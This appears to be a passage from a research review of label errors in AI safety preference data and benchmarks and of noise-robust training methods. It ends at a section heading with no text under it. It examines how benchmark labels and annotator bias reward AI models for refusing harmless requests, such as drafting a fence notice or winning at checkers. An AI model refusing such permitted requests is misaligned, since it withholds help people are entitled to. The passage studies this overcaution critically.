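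### Are model arbitrators independent?

Agreement between models would be strong evidence of an error if the models made their own mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they don't, and that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

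$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With correlations in this range, Song and colleagues' three arbitrators would be worth about two independent ones.

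The open models that agreed with the arbitrators don't provide independent evidence either, because they may have learned from much of the same text, and perhaps from the outputs of similar models. Two of the three also belong to the Qwen family, and a Qwen model selected the pairs to flag. To test whether that selection mattered, Song and colleagues used Gemma3-12B, a Google model, to flag pairs instead. The larger Qwen model still disagreed with 80 percent of the labels that Gemini then marked wrong, so the pattern doesn't depend on Qwen selecting the pairs. But the researchers acknowledge that shared tendencies could explain part of the agreement between models and arbitrators.

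Judges of different kinds can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels. Its data could not show whether this was due to similar training, overly literal reading, disagreement among the human raters or something else.

Models might, for example, share a preference for long answers. In the example about studying for a test, the response the reward models preferred was both much longer and much better, so it can't show whether length or quality mattered. For disputed labels in general, researchers could compare the lengths of the two responses and check whether the arbitrator's verdicts follow the same pattern when both are about equally long. Song and colleagues report no such comparison, although they mention length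 bias as a known problem with model judges.

An arbitrator that ranks harmlessness above helpfulness will also favor a refusal in some helpfulness pairs where the worker was asked only for the more useful answer. Gemini faulted workers for choosing preachy or condescending responses, which may be a sensible standard, but HH-RLHF's harmlessness workers never received it. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of a response can change model judges' safety judgments, and that judges that agree more with humans aren't necessarily less affected.

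The methods are also likely to count minority judgments as errors, because searching for labels that conflict with similar items will, by design, find people who judged differently from those around them. In HH-RLHF, a small group of workers produced most of the data, so even the local consensus may come from very few people. The image from the n-word prompt divided Black annotators from everyone else. A model reviewing it would presumably have marked one group's labels as mistakes, and that verdict would be no more correct if three arbitrators agreed on it.

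### The missing human check

None of the four main studies had people confirm that the disputed labels were wrong. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels for their training audit and used more models for the test set. Liu and colleagues hired three postgraduates to judge the outputs of newly trained models, but not GPT-4's relabeling. Pan and colleagues report noise rates but don't describe a human review of the flagged items.

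Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 91 percent agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, close to the 93 percent among the annotators themselves. These figures don't strongly support using GPT-4 to find label errors, because they come from comparisons between the outputs of different trained models, and the annotators could call a tie. People agree on HH-RLHF pairs only about 60 percent of the time, so those comparisons must have been much easier.

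Better evidence comes from other kinds of datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6 to 21 percent of the items in existing datasets. When models were more than 95 percent confident that a label was wrong, it was a human error over two thirds of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which labels to review, but automatically reversing every flagged label could introduce one new error for every two it corrected. The success rate could well be lower for preference pairs, because people disagree more about them.

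Researchers could test an arbitrator directly by taking 200 random pairs whose labels it called wrong and 200 whose labels it cleared, hiding the labels and verdicts, and having five people compare the responses in each pair. If nearly everyone preferred the rejected response in the first group, the arbitrator would be finding real errors, but if people split three to two, it would mostly be finding close calls. The 2,000 judgments would cost about $600 at the rate de Langis and colleagues paid.

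## What relabeled benchmarks show about safety scores

In a random sample of labels from the HH-RLHF test set, Gemini marked about 18 percent as wrong. Scattered errors in training data partly cancel out, but in a test set each answer is scored against a single label. If that label is wrong, a model that picks the better answer loses the point, however many other items the test contains.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) corrupted random labels in the training data for a small safety classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and harmful. Each additional 10 percent of corrupted labels lowered the classifier's F1 by only 0.81 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually harmful. With 30 percent of the labels corrupted, the classifier still scored 80.56. If 30 percent of the labels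 in a *test* were wrong instead, a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time would appear to be right 66 percent of the time.

### The arithmetic of a wrong answer key

The formula for a reward model's measured accuracy, $e + (1-2e)\,t$, applies to any two-choice test with a random share $e$ of wrong labels, where $t$ is the model's true accuracy. The measured gap between models A and B is therefore

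$$(1-2e)(t_A - t_B)$$

At $e = 0.18$, the factor is 0.64, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.2. Detecting it as reliably as before would take about two and a half times as many items. The loss is smaller with four choices. If wrong keys and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, the factor is $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}e$, and the same gap appears as 3.8 points.

Random errors therefore hide differences rather than create them. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of image-and-text safety benchmarks, relies on this argument to rule out label noise as the cause of a score difference. But it concedes that errors related to the scores could have enlarged the difference. Its human check covered only 20 items.

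Errors that favor one style of response can reverse a ranking. Imagine 1,000 pairs, 100 of which have a label that wrongly prefers a refusal to a helpful answer. Model A has no particular liking for refusals, while model B overrates them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response, 900 correctly labeled pairs | 810 | 820 |
| Picks the better response, 100 wrongly labeled pairs | 90 | 30 |
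| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 82% | 89% |

If the same number of errors were distributed randomly, A would still lead by 82 to 78 percent. Judging whether a ranking is sound therefore requires knowing the direction of the errors as well as their number.

### Photographs and exam questions

Researchers first relabeled standard test sets outside safety. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They flagged suspicious labels with the method behind Cleanlab and showed each flagged item they checked to five online workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

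The workers confirmed 51 percent of the flags on average, which is a reason for caution about Pan and colleagues' Cleanlab rates for preference data. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3 percent and ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to 10.1 percent for sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 5.8 percent. Experts then reviewed a sample of ImageNet photographs that the method had not flagged and found a problem with 16 percent of the labels, which would bring the total close to 20 percent. In most of those photographs, a second label fit equally well or neither label fit, and only 3.2 percent had a clearly better one.

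Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on just the photographs whose labels were corrected, the order nearly reversed. The model that ranked first on the original labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model that had ranked last, rose to first. Part of this is automatic, because a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. The more revealing result is that the best models overall matched the wrong labels most often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn systematic errors, and that developers may have picked designs that scored well on the faulty labels. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabeled photographs rose from about 3 to 9 percent.

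In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) did the same for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They had fourteen experts review 100 random questions per subject, and they estimate that 6.49 percent of all the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. In virology, the share was 57 percent. In the five subjects where they measured agreement on whether a question contained an error, kappa was between 0.64 and 1.0, far higher than for most judgments of harm. The experts could look up a question's source, and often did.

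The reported changes in ranking are less reliable. Among ten models compared on virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from eighth place to joint first when the researchers removed the faulty questions. The reported rise was from 16th place, but that rank comes from a long public leaderboard, not the list of ten. Only 43 virology questions were free of errors. Judging by their scores, the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, so three questions separated first place from last.

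GPT-4's score on human sexuality also fell, from 91 to 43 percent. Label errors can't explain this drop, because more than 80 percent of the questions would have to be faulty. Perhaps the prompt differed between the two tests, or a filter blocked sexual content.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. In the fourteen benchmarks without images, they deleted 310 of 3,062 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, but corrected the answers to only 26. So even in arithmetic and reading comprehension, questions without a single defensible answer were much more common than wrong answer keys.

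For most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad labels explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The revised sets also revealed real failures that people had dismissed as noise. Unreliable labels in a safety test could likewise lead people to overlook real failures, including dangerous answers.

### The ceiling test

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including three that score reward models on safety. They collected the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters per item:

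$$P(\text{model matches the label}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor $c$ is the rate at which very weak models match the label, and the ceiling $d$ is the rate for very strong ones. Weak models might match the label on a sound two-choice item half the time and the strongest ones nearly always, but the strongest models might match a mislabeled item's label 5 percent of the time.

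Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted a curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the answers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

The symbol $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit. A positive difference means that matching the label becomes *less* likely as ability rises. The difference was positive for 874 of the 19,164 items analyzed. The researchers had excluded 137 items where the most popular answer was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer.

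To check the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 other models' arguments for and against each recorded label and had it classify the label as wrong, right or subjective. Excluding items it classified as subjective, it classified 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious labels as wrong. It classified 81 percent of all 874 flagged items as either wrong or subjective, compared with 3 percent of unflagged items.

The 95 percent mostly measures agreement among strong models, because the test finds labels that strong models reject and a strong model then judged those labels. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the remaining models could share its biases. Land and Bikel also reviewed by hand every item with a difference above 0.05. They found many real errors, along with cases where GPT-5.4 had endorsed a label even though either answer was defensible. They don't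 give a separate precision for this review.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label is simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5 percent. Both methods can fail when strong models make the same plausible mistake. The ceiling test flagged 6 of 165 graduate-level science questions whose answers two independent experts had confirmed.

### Refusals marked as correct

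The safety items in these benchmarks are preference pairs, or in RewardBench 2 one correct response and three incorrect ones.

| Safety items | Total | Flagged | Share of analyzed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 583 | 15 | 4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 337 | 24 | 7% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 1,050 | 41 | 6% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 1,016 | 38 | 5% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 1,105 | 46 | 5% |

The percentages exclude items on which all the generative models agreed, many of which were clear safety cases. With those items included, the share is 2.6 percent for RewardBench and about 4 percent for RM-Bench. By comparison, the test flagged 32 percent of RM-Bench's hard chat items and less than 1 percent of grade-school math problems. The safety rates are also far below the 15 to 39 percent from model audits of HH-RLHF, probably because the benchmarks were built with clear contrasts. For harmful prompts,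 RM-Bench pairs a refusal with a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. In every clear safety error that Land and Bikel found in RewardBench, the benchmark marked a refusal of a harmless request as correct. In one, a user wants help drafting a legal notice about a shared fence. The response labeled as better declines and recommends a lawyer, while the other supplies a template and also recommends a lawyer. RM-Bench has a similar case, in which a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers and the "correct" response refuses to help. A reward model that scores refusals of harmless requests below helpful answers loses points on such items, as model A did in the invented example.

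In RewardBench 2, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response marked correct refuses on copyright grounds, while a rejected one offers a short piece of fan fiction. Land and Bikel call the label wrong because fan fiction is not a safety concern. But *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built its safety items from an existing collection of requests that models should not simply fulfill, with written rubrics for judging the responses. It describes pairing one noncompliant response with three compliant ones for each prompt. If the rubric for this prompt told models to decline requests for copyrighted material, the label follows the rubric, and the problem is the rubric itself. New annotators would confirm the label if they used the same rubric and would probably reverse it if they didn't.

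These labels may also inflate the scores of cautious reward models. If all 24 flagged labels were wrong, a model that always picked the better response would score about 93 percent on RewardBench 2's safety items. Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, four specialized reward models scored between 95.8 and 96.9 percent, while four general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic scored between 88 and 91. Some of that gap could exist because the specialized models' choices match overcautious labels more often. This is uncertain because Malik and colleagues used a larger set of 450 prompts, and only six of the 24 labels had a difference above 0.05. If only those six were wrong, a model that always picked the better response would score 98 percent.

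### A reward model that agreed with the errors

On flagged items in the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B chose the recorded response 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models. An accurate reward model should often disagree with the recorded labels on such items.

Skywork's developers trained it on 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, so some test items and their labels may have been in its training data. The developers may instead have chosen data and model versions that did well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't distinguish these explanations because the training data are not public. They add that a model might have the same biases that produced the labels, such as a preference for refusals. Whatever the cause, the unusually frequent agreement with wrong labels seems specific to preferences, because reward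 models did not show it on the factual multiple-choice tests.

The same model leads RewardBench 2 with an average of 84.1, two points ahead of the next model. Land and Bikel reviewed 63 items from that benchmark by hand. If the rates of 78 and 38 percent apply to those items, agreeing with suspicious labels would add about 1.6 points to the average, which is most of the lead. On the safety items alone, it would add less than one point.

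### Tests for safety classifiers

Researchers have relabeled safety tests much less thoroughly than factual ones. WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, XSTest and Aegis are four common tests of whether classifiers recognize harmful text. Nobody appears to have published an independent human relabeling of a random sample from any of them, or a ranking of classifiers on labels corrected that way. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, still uses all but Aegis to compare commercial and open classifiers. Safety labels are harder to check than factual answers because relabelers can't consult a textbook and first have to decide whose policy to apply.

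Most reviews have covered only items on which a model disagreed with the label. *WildGuard* (2024) describes how its team ran GPT-4 on WildGuardTest's annotated items before release and inspected the mismatches by hand. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used a system in which language models debate whether a response violates a written policy. People reviewed the labels the system disputed, and the researchers reversed a label only if all three auditors agreed. They reversed 14.67 percent in the BeaverTails sample and 14.44 percent in the ToxicChat sample.

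Those rates could be too low, because auditors never saw labels that the system and the original annotators both got wrong. The rates also include disagreements caused by different policies, since CourtGuard applied rules from OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons, while BeaverTails annotators had followed their own 14 categories.

Selecting items this way favors the system used to select them, because every reversed label turns one of its errors into a correct answer. On the original BeaverTails labels, one version of CourtGuard was right 75 percent of the time and a competing classifier 80 percent. If the disputed items had been selected using that version, the corrections would raise its accuracy to about 90 percent, while the other classifier would gain only where it had given the same answer. A fair comparison would need a random sample, or items on which at least one of the systems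 gave an answer different from the label.

Developers who review their own classifier's mistakes have the same incentive, but they reach different conclusions. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its classifier's false alarms involved debatable labels, but gives no rate. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), reviewers compared 1,420 failures with the developer's own written standard. When the classifier marked a prompt harmful and the benchmark labeled it safe, the reviewers found the label wrong in only 3 percent of cases.

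*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a better procedure, though only for 84 disputed items. On these items, an automated evaluator had disagreed with people about whether an attack got a model to give a forbidden answer. In a second round, reviewers saw the request and the response but neither earlier verdict. They changed 18 of the 84 human labels (21 percent) and confirmed the rest, so the evaluator was wrong in most of these disputes.

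Broad verdicts can also be more stable than detailed ones. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test built from records of AI agents at work, five of the researchers reviewed every item before release. They changed only five safe/unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. They were correcting existing labels, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

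*Paved with True Intents* reports the largest set of new human labels, covering 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. The prompts were deliberately difficult ones that a classifier had given a probability of harm between 35 and 65 percent. The new labels matched the old ones on 72 percent of the prompts. About 15 percent changed from safe to harmful and 12 percent from harmful to safe, so the overall share of harmful prompts stayed nearly the same.

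The annotators also wrote down what they thought the user wanted to achieve, which may have changed some judgments. But the kappa between annotators was only 0.55, which means two of them would agree on about 78 percent of such prompts if the two labels were equally common. Most of the changes would therefore probably have occurred even if the same group had supplied both sets of labels.

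## How much unstable labels change the trained model

Scattered label errors partly cancel out in training, but at a cost. Suppose that a share $p$ of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that each recorded label then flips with probability $e$. The share of recorded labels that favor A is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Label errors at rate $e$ shrink the better response's lead over an even split from $p - \tfrac12$ to $(1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, but it stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. The harmlessness agreement in BeaverTails implies $e = 0.27$ if all errors are equal and independent. At that rate, a 90 percent preference appears in the labels as a 68 percent preference, and a model with enough data will still learn to favor the better response.

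The main cost is data. The number of labels needed to tell which response leads grows with one over the square of the lead, so flips multiply it by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

which is about 4.7 at $e = 0.27$. At that rate, the 44,000 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF contain about as much information as 9,300 pairs without errors. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a modified version of DPO.

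Random flips also weaken what a model learns, even with unlimited data. If 99 percent of careful annotators reject a harmful response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the safe response a score lead of 4.6. With 27 percent of labels flipped, the lead is only 0.97. In DPO's ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the flips reduce that factor from about 9,800 to 7. Training still makes the harmful response less common, but by much less than it would with clean labels. Developers can compensate by lowering $\beta$, but this also amplifies any wrong preferences the model has learned.

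This case for robustness assumes that flips are independent and equally likely for every pair and in both directions, and that the model learns the general pattern instead of memorizing individual labels. Also, $e$ covers only errors. If people are evenly split on a pair, $p$ is 0.5 with or without flips. The 41 percent reversal rate that de Langis and colleagues found therefore can't simply replace $e$.

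### When the errors lean one way

Suppose users ask borderline questions, such as how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and that annotators choose between a refusal and a careful explanation. In 1,000 such comparisons, careful annotators would prefer the explanation 700 times. The actual annotators favor evasive answers. They wrongly pick the refusal in 36 percent of the comparisons where the explanation is better, and wrongly pick the explanation in 6 percent of the rest. That makes 252 + 18 = 270 errors, the same number as random flips at 27 percent:

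| | No errors | 270 random errors | 270 errors, mostly toward refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favoring the explanation | 700 | 592 | 466 |
| Labels favoring the refusal | 300 | 408 | 534 |

A model still learns to explain rather than refuse when the label errors are random. If the errors are systematic, it learns to refuse, and more data with the same errors would only reinforce the refusals.

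Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the general case with a separate flip rate for each direction:

$$p' = (1-e_A)\,p + e_B\,(1-p)$$

Here $e_A$ is the chance that a label that should favor A flips to B, and $e_B$ is the chance of the reverse. With the rates in the example, the model learns the wrong preference when between 50 and 76 percent of careful annotators favor the explanation. It learns the right one when more than 76 percent do.

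These 270 errors would make up only 0.6 percent of a dataset with 44,000 pairs. The overall error rate can therefore be low even when the preference on one kind of request is reversed.

Leniency distorts safe/unsafe labels more than preferences. If annotators underrate the harm in every response, they may still choose the same response from a pair, because both seem milder. But suppose 60 percent of careful annotators would call an answer unsafe, and the actual annotators miss 30 percent of those cases. Then only 42 percent of the labels are "unsafe", and a cost model like the one Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails would classify the answer as safe. The harm ratings in PluriHarms may be too lenient, although the ceiling of the rating scale could also explain why they look that way.

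### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers test robustness to label errors by treating one set of labels as correct, flipping some of them and training on the result. In an influential early study at Google, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on existing human preferences. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of responses for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing Anthropic's dialogues. The researchers used the reward model to label the pairs, treated those labels as correct, and introduced errors at rates from 5 to 50 percent.

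The reward model compared the model's responses from before and after DPO. Up to an error rate of 30 percent, each 10-point increase in error lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, a 10-point increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This matches the formula, since $1-2e$ falls by a quarter between error rates of 10 and 20 percent but by half between 40 and 45 percent. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45 percent and lost its advantage only at 50. Later papers often repeat that 10 points of noise can lower performance by 30 points, which happens only when the labels are already close to random.

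Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error: purely random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips caused by adding noise to the reward scores. All three did about equal damage at the same overall rate. None of them favored a particular kind of response, so the experiment doesn't cover annotators who lean toward refusals. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, didn't help, but removing pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error.

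*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies which data tolerate flipped labels best. In the theory, the model represents prompts as points on a sphere, with one cluster for each correct answer. If the clusters are compact and far apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero until the flip rate $e$ nears one half. If the clusters overlap, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, and faster for looser clusters.

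To check this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's sets of statements about AI behavior, flipping from 0 to 50 percent of the labels, with ten runs at each rate. They compared "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between agents that can't communicate), which had well-separated clusters, with "desire to remove safety precautions", whose clusters were closer together. Accuracy on the second behavior started to fall steadily at a lower flip rate. The same happened with DPO and two related training methods.

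The result suggests that flipped labels affect borderline cases first, but two behaviors are too few to show that safety questions in general are harder to separate. Classifying short statements is also simpler than comparing long responses. A version of the model trained to follow instructions separated the clusters better and tolerated more flips, while a model with 3 billion parameters did worse. Current frontier models may therefore tolerate random flips better than the models in these experiments, which had at most 9 billion parameters.

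### Random flips and length-dependent flips

The clearest evidence that the pattern of errors matters comes from Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after flipping up to 40 percent of the labels. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they selected pairs by response length so that the labels favored shorter responses. They compared DPO with Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand unreliable pairs, and with their own method, GAPO. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each model ranked the recorded choice higher:

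| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

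Flipping 40 percent of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by 6.3 points, while flipping only 10 percent based on length lowered it by 11.6. Dr.DPO held up well under random flips, but its score fell below 50 percent under length-dependent ones, which means it had learned the wrong rule and applied it to new pairs. A method that protects against random errors may therefore not protect against a shared bias.

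Small differences in the table mean little. DPO did better with 20 percent length-dependent flips than with 10, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs. The gap between the two kinds of flips is much too large to come from that variation.

Cho and colleagues chose an artificial bias that is easy to describe. Real annotators may have weaker biases, or several that partly offset each other, so we can't assume that the existing errors in HH-RLHF cause a drop of the same size.

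### Correcting the loss for random flips

If developers know how often labels flip, they can correct for it. Let $\ell_A$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the label "A is better" and $\ell_B$ the loss for the opposite label. Suppose A really is better. The recorded label is then A with probability $1-e$ and B with probability $e$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a mixture of the two losses, with weight $c_1$ on the recorded label and $c_2$ on its opposite, that equals the correct loss on average:

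$$(1-e)(c_1\ell_A + c_2\ell_B) + e\,(c_1\ell_B + c_2\ell_A) = \ell_A$$

The terms with $\ell_A$ must add up to one and those with $\ell_B$ must cancel:

$$c_1(1-e) + c_2\,e = 1 \qquad\qquad c_1\,e + c_2(1-e) = 0$$

Solving these two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}} - e\,\ell_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.27$, this is 1.59 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.59 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, the subtraction cancels the flipped labels' effect on the loss. The two large terms also make individual updates less reliable, so the method needs more data.

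Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust DPO loss on movie reviews written by GPT-2 large, using a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. When they flipped labels with 40 percent probability, ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed error rate of 10 percent, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51 percent over its starting point, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO.

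The correction works only if the assumed rate is right. In the ideal case, it converts a recorded share $p'$ into

$$\frac{p' - e}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the real error rate is 10 percent but the developer assumes 27 percent. A 70 percent preference appears in the labels as 66 percent, and the correction turns it into 85 percent. A 90 percent preference appears as 82 percent and becomes 120 percent. No probability can be that high, so the loss keeps falling as the model pushes the two scores further apart.

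Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed error rate by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out labels, but those labels contain the same errors. In the ideal case, moderate changes to the assumed rate also leave the order of the two responses unchanged, so accuracy on held-out pairs is little help in choosing the rate. Agreement statistics don't identify the right rate either, because evenly split opinions lower agreement just as errors do.

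### Ignoring labels that contradict the model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they say also works when the assumed rate is too high. It trains the model to predict the recorded label, with the possibility of a flip built into the prediction:

$$\ell_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

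Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score lead over the rejected one. The main difference from robust DPO is in the weight that each label gets in an update. With an assumed rate of 27 percent, the weights are:

| Current scores | DPO | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the label by 2 points | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Contradict the label by 2 points | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| Contradict the label by 5 points | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.01 |

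UDPO almost ignores a label that strongly contradicts the model. That helps when the label is a mistake, but it could be harmful when the label is right and the model is confidently wrong. If a model strongly favors a dangerous answer to a rare request, the few labels against that answer will have little effect.

The claim that a high assumed error rate does no harm also depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that each pair has one correct answer, on which everyone would agree without noise. This assumption seldom holds for safety data, so the method can remove a minority view along with the errors. If 70 percent of people prefer a refusal and nobody makes a mistake, an assumed error rate of 27 percent raises that share to 93 percent in the trained model, and a rate of 40 percent makes the preference unanimous.

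In experiments, UDPO did well. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and had GPT-5 compare its responses with those of the model before preference training:

| Additional random flips | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 81.6% | 85.6% |

Even ordinary DPO won about 70 percent of comparisons after researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels, which were already unstable. If 27 percent of the labels were wrong to begin with, about 45 percent would have been wrong after the flips.

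### Modeling errors pair by pair

Wang and colleagues extend their theory to error rates that vary from pair to pair, as long as no pair's rate exceeds the assumed one, but they tested only random flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the model assigns them, and their score difference. FA-DPO alternates between updating this error model and updating the language model.

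The test of FA-DPO used simulated label errors that depended on features of the responses. With 40 percent of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B's accuracy on unflipped test labels was 51.9 percent with DPO, 47.7 percent with robust DPO and 70.8 percent with FA-DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.0, 64.0 and 78.9 percent. Robust DPO, which corrects every pair by the same amount, did slightly worse than standard DPO, which makes no correction.

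FA-DPO had a considerable advantage in this test because the flips came from a formula of the same type as its error model. The simulation flipped a label whenever the formula gave a high enough probability, and the trained error model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the formula's. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a formula. The method also can't determine from single labels whether a pattern is an error. If annotators choose short refusals, for example, they may have been hurried or may really consider short refusals better.

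Other methods had more trouble identifying flipped labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20 percent of labels at random, only 30 percent of the pairs in GAPO's lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels. Qu and colleagues trained a small network to weight pairs in HH-RLHF. With 40 percent of labels flipped at random, its average weight was 0.52 for correct labels and 0.50 for flipped ones.

Several labels per pair would make the problem easier to handle. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that discourages a model from becoming confident when annotators are divided. The method needs an estimate of the share of people who prefer each response, which dataset makers can get by averaging votes. With a single label per pair, as in HH-RLHF, the method is identical to ordinary DPO unless the developer adds artificial uncertainty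 to the labels.

### Success measured on labels from the same source

Most of these experiments measure success with the same source that supplied the correct labels. Gao and colleagues used one reward model for both, and so did Kim and colleagues in their main evaluation. Cho and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and tested on its test labels. If Anthropic's workers had the same bias in the training and test labels, a model that learned that bias would score higher.

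Random errors in the test labels hide part of the damage from flipped training labels because they shrink any measured difference in accuracy. If 27 percent of the HH-RLHF test labels are wrong at random, DPO's measured fall from 63.3 to 57.0 percent corresponds to a fall in true accuracy from about 79 to 65 percent. The "0% flips" baseline in such an experiment also contains label errors.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can also fail to reflect changes in what a model writes. In one of the tests by Xu and colleagues, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9 to 93.5 percent, but its win rate against the model before DPO fell from 87 to 34 percent. The chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, HH Golden, are easy to tell apart, so a model can rank them correctly and still write poor responses.

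Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as judges. These models don't depend directly on the original annotators, but they have their own biases, and neither team reports having people check the models' judgments.

### Claims about reducing gross harm

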